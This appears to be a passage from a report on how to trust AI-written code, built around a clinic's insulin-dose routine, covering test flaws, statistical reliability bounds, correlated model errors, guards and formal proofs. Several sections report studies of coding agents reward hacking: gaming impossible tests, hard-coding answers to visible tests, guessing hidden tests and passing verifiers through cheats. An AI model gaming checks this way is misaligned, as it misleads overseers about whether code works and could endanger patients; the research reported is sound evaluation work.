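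The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. For example, one problem's tests covered three faults, although its description included only one of them, in a mathematical function.

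OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Of the 731 tasks, AI-assisted reviewers found 200 broken and human engineers found 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI-assisted reviewers did so in 4.1%.

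Most of these faults make tests reject good code, which wastes time but is safer for a patient than accepting bad code. But a team that sees many false failures may get used to overriding them. Tests that check too little are a more serious concern for the clinic, because they produce no failure that would make somebody look at the test.

### Passing without doing the task

An AI coding agent usually works until the tests pass, so any gap between the tests and the task gives it a way to pass without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. To measure it, they can give an agent tests that no correct program can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses problems in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so an agent that passes them all must have broken the rules or written incorrect code to match that value.

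*Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often the model gamed the tests on impossible coding problems, as of April 2026. It did so in more than a third of cases, and in a fifth when the prompt told it not to, so an instruction not to cheat is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic's earlier models gamed the tests more often. Newer models have since replaced Mythos Preview, and few real tasks are impossible, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat on an ordinary task.

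*Held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, are better evidence than visible tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the held-out tests combined them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The specification required the combinations, so a complete program would pass both sets.

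Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close it. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size was only a rough predictor. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines of stored answers to the visible tests.

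Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh, because an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would produce the same gap. For an acceptance decision, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests overstated how well the program worked. A dose routine is much smaller than that program, so its gap should be smaller, but the app around it may be large.

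Held-out tests lose their value once the agent learns what is in them. If the clinic reports each hidden-test failure back to the agent, the agent can fit its code to those cases, and the clinic needs new tests. Tests can also leak through training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some SWE-bench Verified problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

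Models can also guess at tests they haven't seen. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs the Senior SWE-Bench benchmark, published notes that agents wrote while working on it. One agent noted that it was doing a benchmark task with a planted bug. Another planned to accept several alternative names for a setting so that hidden tests would work with its code. The clinic's private cases are much less likely to leak than a public benchmark, and writing them takes little effort.

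### Checking against a trusted original

Testing is at its strongest when a program already exists that does the right thing. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had more than half a million lines of code in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Bun's tests are in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts, he merged the new version only after the full suite passed on every platform, with no test skipped or deleted. On Linux that meant 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

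The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line did necessary work inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so a feature that had worked in development failed for users. Another regression came from a leftover placeholder number, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded that limit. After the merge, the team began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read files and code. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

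Nineteen regressions is a very good result for a translation of this size, and human reviewers would be unlikely to do as well by reading a million new lines. The regressions also show that a million checks can miss errors.

In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Andreas Kling (2026), who leads the Ladybird web browser project, describes using AI tools to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks. He used the original program as the oracle, requiring the new version's output to match it byte for byte. The new version passed more than 65,000 tests with no regressions. He then browsed the web with both versions running side by side, comparing their output on every piece of JavaScript they met. This extended the check beyond the test suite's inputs, because the original can supply the expected output for any page he visits.

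A translation can also copy the original's faults. One of Bun's regressions involved an off-by-one error that the Rust version had copied from the Zig code. If the clinic had an old calculator that assumed mg/dL, a perfect translation of it would have the same unit error.

Paul Dix, a co-founder of the database company InfluxData, argues that AI can produce and refine highly complex software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He rejects the view that the Bun rewrite counts for less because the AI had an oracle to compare against. Bun is good evidence for his claim, but the condition is much harder to meet for a new requirement, which usually has no such oracle. If a program already handled the clinic's mix of meters correctly, the clinic could use that program instead of new code.

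Before anyone can write a test for the routine, somebody has to decide what it should do with each kind of reading, including a "10.0" that arrives without a unit. The clinic might trust its old calculator for readings in mg/dL, ask a nurse to work out doses for readings in mmol/L, and use general rules for the rest. The nurse should start from the display of a real meter, because starting from the number 180 already assumes the unit.

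## How much testing a low failure rate requires, and when checks are independent

Suppose the clinic has settled the correct dose for each kind of reading, and the routine passes every test. It could still occasionally be wrong on inputs nobody tried. If the testers draw their inputs at random from real use, they can calculate an upper limit on how often the routine is wrong.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the probability that the routine gets a randomly chosen dose wrong. It gets one dose right with probability 1 − p, and n doses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the p that solves

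(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper bound on p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, p is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one dose in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. Here, 95% confidence means that a routine with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

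A failure rate of one in 10,000 doses may not be low enough. If 1,000 patients each take three mealtime doses a day, a routine with a rate just below that would give someone a wrong dose every three or four days.

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is far harder to demonstrate. It takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such a strict limit is not absurd. Even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

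Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the trend doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Frequent bugs appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

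The insulin routine is much easier to test than a flight computer, because it runs only a few times a day for each patient. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their standard. A program with one input a day would need 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. Working out the right answers is still the slow part, since a nurse who spent one minute on each of 30,000 doses would need 500 hours.

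### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose one patient in 50 has a meter set to mmol/L. A random sample of 30,000 real readings would include about 600 from these patients, and the unit error would show up almost immediately. If all 30,000 readings were in mg/dL, the test would miss the error, and the clinic would have an upper limit on the failure rate only for mg/dL users.

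The runs also have to be independent. If all 30,000 readings come from ten patients, the clinic has learned little about other patients' meters and settings. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The expected doses also have to be right, or the clinic will count wrong doses as clean runs.

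Finally, the code has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so a clean record from before a change says little about the code after it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put numbers on this. If the old version fails with a known probability p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new version's expected failure probability could be as high as

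1 − (1 − p) × c

With p at one in 10,000 and c at 99%, the formula gives about one in 100. The figure is so high because the formula assumes that if the new version is worse, it fails every time. Tests of the new version would soon lower the figure, but the old version's record alone can't justify a lower one.

This matters more with AI, because a coding agent can rewrite the routine in a minute, perhaps as a side effect of another request. The clinic can rerun its stored tests just as quickly, but it needs to replace them once the agent has learned from their failures, as with any held-out tests. Keeping the dose routine in a separate file that the agent can't edit is probably simpler, because changes to the rest of the app then leave the routine's record intact.

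### Starting from a belief that the code is fault-free

Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program, t hours without a failure give only even odds of another t hours without one. Most assessors do know something, such as how the developers built and checked the code. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this knowledge with test results, and requires assessors to state only beliefs they can defend.

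In the simplest version, the assessor gives only the probability that the code has no faults. The calculation also depends on how often the code would fail if it did have a fault. Nobody knows that rate, so Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use whichever value gives the worst prediction. This is an intermediate rate, high enough to affect patients but low enough for the fault to have escaped the tests. Patients would hardly ever encounter a fault with a tiny failure rate, and if faulty code failed every time, a single clean run would prove that the code had no fault.

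Suppose the clinic is 90% confident that the routine is fault-free, and then sees 30,000 runs without an error. It wants to know the chance that the next 30,000 doses will all be right.

1. The worst failure rate for this question is about one in 42,000 doses. A faulty routine with that rate has a 49% chance of passing all 30,000 tests.
2. The tests cut the probability of a fault from 10% to 0.1 × 0.49 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49), or about 5%.
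3. A faulty routine has a 51% chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000 doses. The overall chance of a failure is therefore about 2.6%.

The clinic can be at least 97.4% confident that all 30,000 doses will be correct. The prior belief alone would support only 90% confidence, and the tests alone only 50%. If the clinic had started with 50% confidence that the routine was fault-free, its confidence in 30,000 correct doses after the tests would be about 83%.

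The tests help less the further ahead the clinic looks. The figure is 92.7% for the next 300,000 doses and falls back towards 90% for longer periods. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to more detailed prior beliefs and to tests that include failures. They also stress that an assumption can be cautious for one question and not for another, so the clinic would have to redo the calculation for each claim it wants to make.

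In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this method to address the 340,000-year problem. If engineers are already 95% confident that an aircraft system is fault-free, n hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be failure-free. So 10,000 hours of testing could justify confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, when few aircraft have the system. The record from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on.

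This is a sensible way to introduce a system gradually, but it depends heavily on the initial 95%. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives a worst-case chance of 96.4% that the system will run for 10n hours without failure, so the tests have added only 1.4 percentage points.

It is hard to justify 95% confidence that AI-written code is fault-free from the model's past successes. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A clinic would therefore need 18 fault-free routines from the same model to reach 95%. It would also have to be sure that those 18 had no faults and that the new routine was a similar task, and a new release of the model might mean starting again. A proof that covers every input, discussed in the next section, is a better basis for such confidence.

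### Checks that miss the same faults

The clinic can also add checks, such as a second reviewer or another AI model. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If they are independent, the second misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so 1% of all faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both, the same as with one check.

Two checks may tend to miss the same faults even when the people running them never communicate, because some faults are harder to find than others. The table gives an invented example in which each check still misses 10% of faults overall.

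| Faults | Share of all faults | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

The checks are independent within each row, yet together they miss almost seven times as many faults as the simple multiplication predicts. The unit error is hard for code reviewers to find, so a second reviewer would probably miss it too. A nurse who compares the dose screen with the meter will also make mistakes, but probably different ones.

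The clinic can plant 100 faults to measure how often both checks miss the same one. If each check misses ten and the checks are independent, the expected number missed by both is 10 × 10 / 100, or one. If both miss the same seven, the clinic should look for a different kind of second check.

### Many versions of one program

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, all the versions run on every input and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal with three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

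In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on only about seven inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

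Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The team traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

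Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible trios had no failures. Ron and colleagues conclude that the approach is useful engineering, which seems fair when extra versions are so easy to produce. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

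Some of the overlap in failures remains even when specifications are precise. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 precisely specified programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. Changing the model helped much more than changing the language or the prompt, so a clinic that wants a second version should get it from a different model.

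Even a perfect result in such an experiment could not establish independence at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not produce a joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

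### Models that agree on wrong answers

AI models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question on Colombian law wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models agree on an answer, they may all have made the same plausible mistake.

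*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is nobody's fault, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research. Still, the practical consequence is large. When people average n estimates whose errors have correlation r, the average is worth about

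n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.77, the average for these pairs, three models are worth about 1.2.

The same problem affects models that judge each other's work, since the judge may be prone to the same errors as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. So a more accurate judge may make fewer mistakes, but those it does make may be more like the writer's. One possible reason is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and more accurate models tend to choose those. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula above, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when their errors have a correlation of about 0.44, well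 below the figure for the forecasters.

Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these studies, so the exact figures will change. But a clinic should not assume that the overlap will shrink as models improve.

### Guards

Another way to combine two components is to make one so simple that it may have no faults. A *guard* is a small, fully understood component that limits what a complex one can do. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for systems that contain AI, because people then need little trust in the AI.

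The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a similar design. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what reliability claims such a pair can justify.

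Call the complex system A and the simple one B. If A works on a given occasion, the reactor is safe. If B has no faults, the reactor is safe whatever A does. A dangerous failure therefore requires A to fail and B to have a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about B, that if it has any fault it fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

Multiplying is valid here, though it was not for the missile programs. Two programs that sometimes fail may both fail on the same hard input. But whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so A's failure on a particular input doesn't make a fault in B any more likely.

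The formula treats the two probabilities as known, but people have to estimate them. One mistake, such as a wrong requirement that the builders of A and B both followed, could undermine both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the chance that a common cause defeats both systems. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of a fault, and C is one in 100,000. The total is about two in 100,000, and improving A or B would not reduce the half that comes from C.

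A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a common cause can disable a guard. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer had affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system. They advise designers to have guards monitor what matters for the safety of the whole aircraft, such as fuel in the tanks, rather than whether each component meets its requirements.

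For insulin, a separate cap can block any dose above 10 units. Suppose 30,000 clean runs have shown that the routine returns more than 10 units less than once in 10,000 doses, and the clinic estimates a 1% chance that the cap is faulty. The chance that a patient gets more than 10 units is then at most about one in a million, plus C. Showing this by testing the routine alone would take 3 million clean runs. To keep C small, the coding agent should not be able to change the cap, and the cap should have its own copy of the limit. If the routine and the cap both read the limit from one settings file, typing 100 instead of 10 in that file makes both allow doses of up to 100 units.

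The cap would help if the unit error went the other way. A routine that expected mmol/L and received 180 would calculate about 84 units for the sample patient, and the cap would stop that dose. If the cap lowered the dose to 10 units instead of blocking it, the patient would get 3 units too many rather than 77.

The cap does not catch the original error, because 2.75 units is below 10. It also does not stop an overdose of 9 units for somebody who needs 2. The multiplication applies only to the failure that the cap can prevent, so the one-in-a-million figure does not measure how often patients get too little insulin.

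Catching the underdose requires a guard on the reading. Glucose levels from 20 to 600 mg/dL correspond to about 1 to 33 mmol/L, so a guard that blocks the dose calculation for any number below 40 would catch every mmol/L reading in that range. It would also block true readings below 40 mg/dL, but a patient with glucose that low needs sugar and urgent help, not mealtime insulin. The guard has to check the meter's latest number, because a running average like the one in the *AIDCare* prototype can hide a single misread value.

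## Proving code correct against a specification

However many readings the clinic tests, some inputs will remain untested. *Formal verification* covers these too, by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification on every input. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, a computer can check the proof. The calculations in the last section required a good reason to believe, before any testing, that a routine is fault-free. A proof provides one, as long as "fault" means a departure from the specification.

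### A worked proof

The specification used in a proof is usually a *contract*, which consists of a *precondition* that must be true before the code runs and a *postcondition* that must be true afterwards. The routine below finds the largest number in a list `a`. Programmers count positions from 0, so `a[0]` is the first number.

```
requires: a contains at least one number
ensures:  m is one of the numbers in a
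ensures:  no number in a is greater than m

m = a[0]
k = 1
while k < length of a:
    invariant: k ≤ length of a
    invariant: m is one of the first k numbers
    invariant: none of the first k numbers is greater than m
    if a[k] > m: m = a[k]
    k = k + 1
return m
```

Both postconditions are necessary. For the list 5, 3, 7, the first alone would allow the answer 3, and the second alone would allow 1,000.

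The loop is the hard part, because the list can have any length and the proof can't go through every possible number of rounds. It relies instead on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true each time the computer reaches the top of the loop. For 5, 3, 7, m is 5 when k is 1, still 5 when k is 2, and 7 when k is 3. Each time, m is the largest of the first k numbers. Proving this for every list takes four steps:

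1. The invariant is true at the start. The precondition guarantees a first number, and m is trivially the largest of that one number.
2. Each round keeps it true. Suppose m is the largest of the first k numbers. If the next number is greater, the code makes it the new m. Otherwise the old m is still the largest. In both cases m is now the largest of the first k + 1.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postconditions. The loop ends when k reaches the length of the list, so "the first k numbers" are now the whole list.
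4. The loop does end, because k grows by one each round and the length stays the same.

A person or an AI writes the contract, the code and the invariant, and a verifier checks the steps. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which translates each step into a logical formula and passes it to a program called a solver (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*). For step 2, the solver looks for a list and values of k and m that satisfy the invariant before a round and break it afterwards. If it proves that none exist, the step holds for every list. Verus does much the same for programs written in Rust. In Lean, whoever writes the proof has to supply more of the argument, and Lean's kernel checks it step by step.

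A failed proof doesn't show that the code is wrong. A proof can fail because the claim is false, but also because the invariant is too weak, a fact is missing, or the solver has too much to consider at once (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*). Without the line "m is one of the first k numbers", for example, the routine would still work, but the verifier could no longer prove the first postcondition.

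### A limit on the dose

The clinic's routine has no loop, so its proof is shorter:

```
raw = carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active
if raw < 0:  return 0
if raw > 10: return 10
return raw
```

The claim is that the dose is always between 0 and the cap of 10 units. The code can finish in three ways. If raw is negative, it returns 0. If raw is above 10, it returns 10. It reaches the last line only when raw is between 0 and 10. The claim therefore holds for every patient and every meal.

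Trying to prove the code correct also exposes some assumptions. A ratio or sensitivity of zero would make the routine divide by zero, so the verifier rejects the code until a precondition rules that out. If the cap is a setting rather than fixed at 10, another precondition must rule out negative values, because with a cap of −1 the routine could return a dose of −1.

For this one claim, the proof is much stronger evidence than 30,000 clean test runs. But a routine containing only `return 0` satisfies the same contract. So does the routine with the unit error, since 2.75 is also between 0 and 10.

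A stronger contract has to mention the unit:

- If the reading is in mg/dL, let g be the reading. If it is in mmol/L, let g be 18 times the reading.
- If the reading has no unit, return an error instead of a dose.
- Otherwise, the dose equals carbohydrate / ratio + (g − target) / sensitivity − active, raised to 0 if it is negative and lowered to 10 if it is above 10.

Now `return 0` fails, because the sample patient should get 7 units. The faulty routine also fails, because it returns 2.75 for a reading of 10.0 mmol/L, where the contract requires 7.

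This contract is about as long as the code and repeats its formula, so both could contain the same mistake. If both added the active insulin instead of subtracting it, the proof would still succeed. One remedy is to prove a property that should follow from the contract, such as "more active insulin never raises the dose", because that proof would fail if the sign were wrong.

The contract also has a gap. A patient with a glucose of 60 mg/dL is already low, but for the sample meal the formula gives 6 − 1 − 1, or 4 units, and the proof still holds because that dose satisfies the contract. The clinic can add a lower limit like *AIDCare*'s, but only if someone notices that it is missing. Errors can also occur outside the routine, as when the meter attaches the wrong unit to a reading or the app displays a dose of 7 as 70.

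### How well AI writes proofs

Performance depends heavily on what the AI has to write. *P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the model writes only the proof, the code and the proof, or the specification as well. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) published 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often nine models could write code and prove that it met them. Most of the solutions needed fewer than 100 lines. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set 77 harder tasks from algorithm textbooks, with matching specifications in three languages.

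| Tasks, with the specification given | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Short tasks, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Textbook algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's textbook programs passed the verifier. The lower figure excludes programs that passed through a cheat, for example assuming a contradiction (from which anything follows), and programs that used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. A simpler algorithm can pass because a contract for sorting a list, for example, normally doesn't specify how fast the sorting has to be.

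These results are already out of date for small programs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 programming-contest problems, which came to 1,325 theorems. It proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved all 50 of the hardest at its lowest effort setting, but Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of the sample it tried.

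When the same benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, had proved only 14%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had a single attempt and worked in Verus. Opus could submit a proof up to 40 times and run Lean any number of times between submissions, though it usually needed only one submission. Feedback from the checker seems to matter a lot. *Eureka* (2026) reports that, on another set of Lean tasks, AI systems that revise their proofs using Lean's feedback each prove at least 84.7%, while general-purpose models without it prove 10.6% to 19.6%, even with 128 tries.

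Larger programs are harder to prove correct because their parts depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, again supplied in advance. The best agent wrote and fully proved 27 of the projects, but it proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents sometimes rewrote one piece of code to make its proof easier, which broke proofs elsewhere.

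People working with an AI can prove more. Wesselink and his colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 difficult algorithms in about 74,500 lines of Dafny. Claude drafted both the contracts and the proofs, and a person reviewed each contract before the proof work began. The algorithms were all famous, so the models had probably seen them in training, and the team doesn't claim that the method would work as well on unfamiliar code.

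There is much less evidence about how well a model can write a specification by itself. On the contest problems, GPT-5.5 turned 92% of the English descriptions into working code but only 48% into adequate specifications. It succeeded at specification, code and proof together on 5.3%. Current models are probably better, but Serbanuta and his colleagues tested only proofs. In Erfan's study of 11 problems, the best open-weight model produced all three parts and satisfied the verifier on ten. The team also ran outside tests on the programs, because a model can satisfy a verifier with a trivial specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that when a model writes the specification first and then codes to it, any inadequacy in the specification also constrains the code.

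The clinic is in this last position, with a request in English and no formal specification. The near-perfect results on proofs therefore apply only after somebody has written the specification, the step on which models have performed worst.

### What "verified" can mean

A verifier confirms that code meets its contract, but the contract may require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" figure mixes up three questions:

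- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's contract refer to a separately defined specification?
- Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

They illustrate the difference with the task of finding the largest number in a list. A program with no postcondition can pass the verifier, which then has to prove little more than that the program stops and doesn't crash. If the program has a postcondition that refers to a rule called `MaxCorrect`, the answer to the second question is also yes. But if that rule accepts any number that isn't negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 counts as verified.

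Researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier group's method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of those it accepted, 1.9% were tied to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition.

The team copied the earlier group's prompt word for word. That prompt includes an example with no postcondition, and the model produced programs of the same kind, so the result doesn't measure how well Claude writes specifications. It does show that somebody who hasn't seen the contracts may learn little from a 99.1% acceptance rate.

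Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A program's postcondition may directly require the result to be twice x, which is meaningful without a reference to a separate rule. A program can also refer to a separate rule that is always true and therefore constrains nothing. Their check takes less than a hundredth of a second and is useful for finding contracts that deserve a closer look, but it can't determine what a contract means.

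The team's own system rejects any program that fails this check. Even so, accepting every fully verified program would have meant accepting 124 of 1,080 (11%) that failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (15%) on another. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the team didn't trace each failure, and some may come from the translation out of Dafny, from the way the parts fit together, or from faulty tests.

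A program can also be correct even if its specification is wrong. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them had specifications that passed further checks. A program whose specification fails those checks may be safe to use today, but its proof is poor protection because the next version could be wrong and still satisfy the specification.

### Checking the specification

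The most direct way to check a specification is to test whether it accepts answers known to be right and rejects answers known to be wrong. The clinic's two contracts compare as follows for the sample patient with a reading of 10.0 mmol/L.

| Dose | "Between 0 and 10" | Contract with units |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2.75 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 12 | Rejects | Rejects |

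Two wrong doses are enough to show that the first contract is too weak, and a tester can try them without reading any code. A tester who tried only the correct dose of 7 would conclude that both contracts were fine.

Not every specification can be tested this way. The contest benchmark includes right and wrong answers for most of its problems, but Serbanuta and colleagues could use them to confirm only 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications. In many of the other cases, the specification covered too many values to try, or the tests didn't finish. AI agents reviewed some of these individually and a sample of the rest, and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a test, for the reasons that apply to any AI review.

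Testing a specification can still miss errors. *AlgoVeri* cites a finding that 10% of the specifications in another benchmark had errors despite such testing, so it had experts write and review its own. For some of the hardest tasks, it also proves that each clause can be satisfied, because code can trivially meet a contract whose precondition is impossible. It then shows that each clause is needed by removing it and finding an unwanted result that the remaining clauses allow. For example, if a sorting contract only requires the output to be in order, a program can return any sorted list, whatever the input was.

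*Vero* has the agents under test help check the specifications. An agent that can't prove a specification may instead submit a proof that no code could satisfy it, or that the benchmark's own reference code violates it. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This approach makes sense for the clinic too, because an agent that can't report a bad specification has more reason to look for a way around it.

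Another approach is to have two people or models write the specification separately from the same request, then use a solver to find an input on which the two versions differ. For example, an input of 10.0 mmol/L would expose the difference between a specification that converts units and one that doesn't. The second author should know different things from the first, so here it should probably be a diabetes nurse working with someone who can write specifications.

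Finally, a person has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want, which is feasible only if the specification is short. Even for a one-line postcondition, they also have to read the definition of every term in it, because weakening a definition weakens the contract without changing its text. Wesselink and colleagues therefore use a tool that locks the approved contract and every definition it depends on, so Claude can't change any of them without explicit human approval.

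Each of these checks matters. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated, so in roughly a quarter of the sample the AI had proved something other than what people intended.

### FORGE

Most of this work asks the AI to write in a language designed for proofs, which few companies use. FORGE, a system that Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published in June 2026, starts from written requirements and ends with verified Java, one of the most common programming languages. It works in seven phases:

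1. People and the system prepare a list of numbered requirements.
2. Claude writes the Java in stages, recording which requirement each part implements.
3. A program parses the Java into a structured model.
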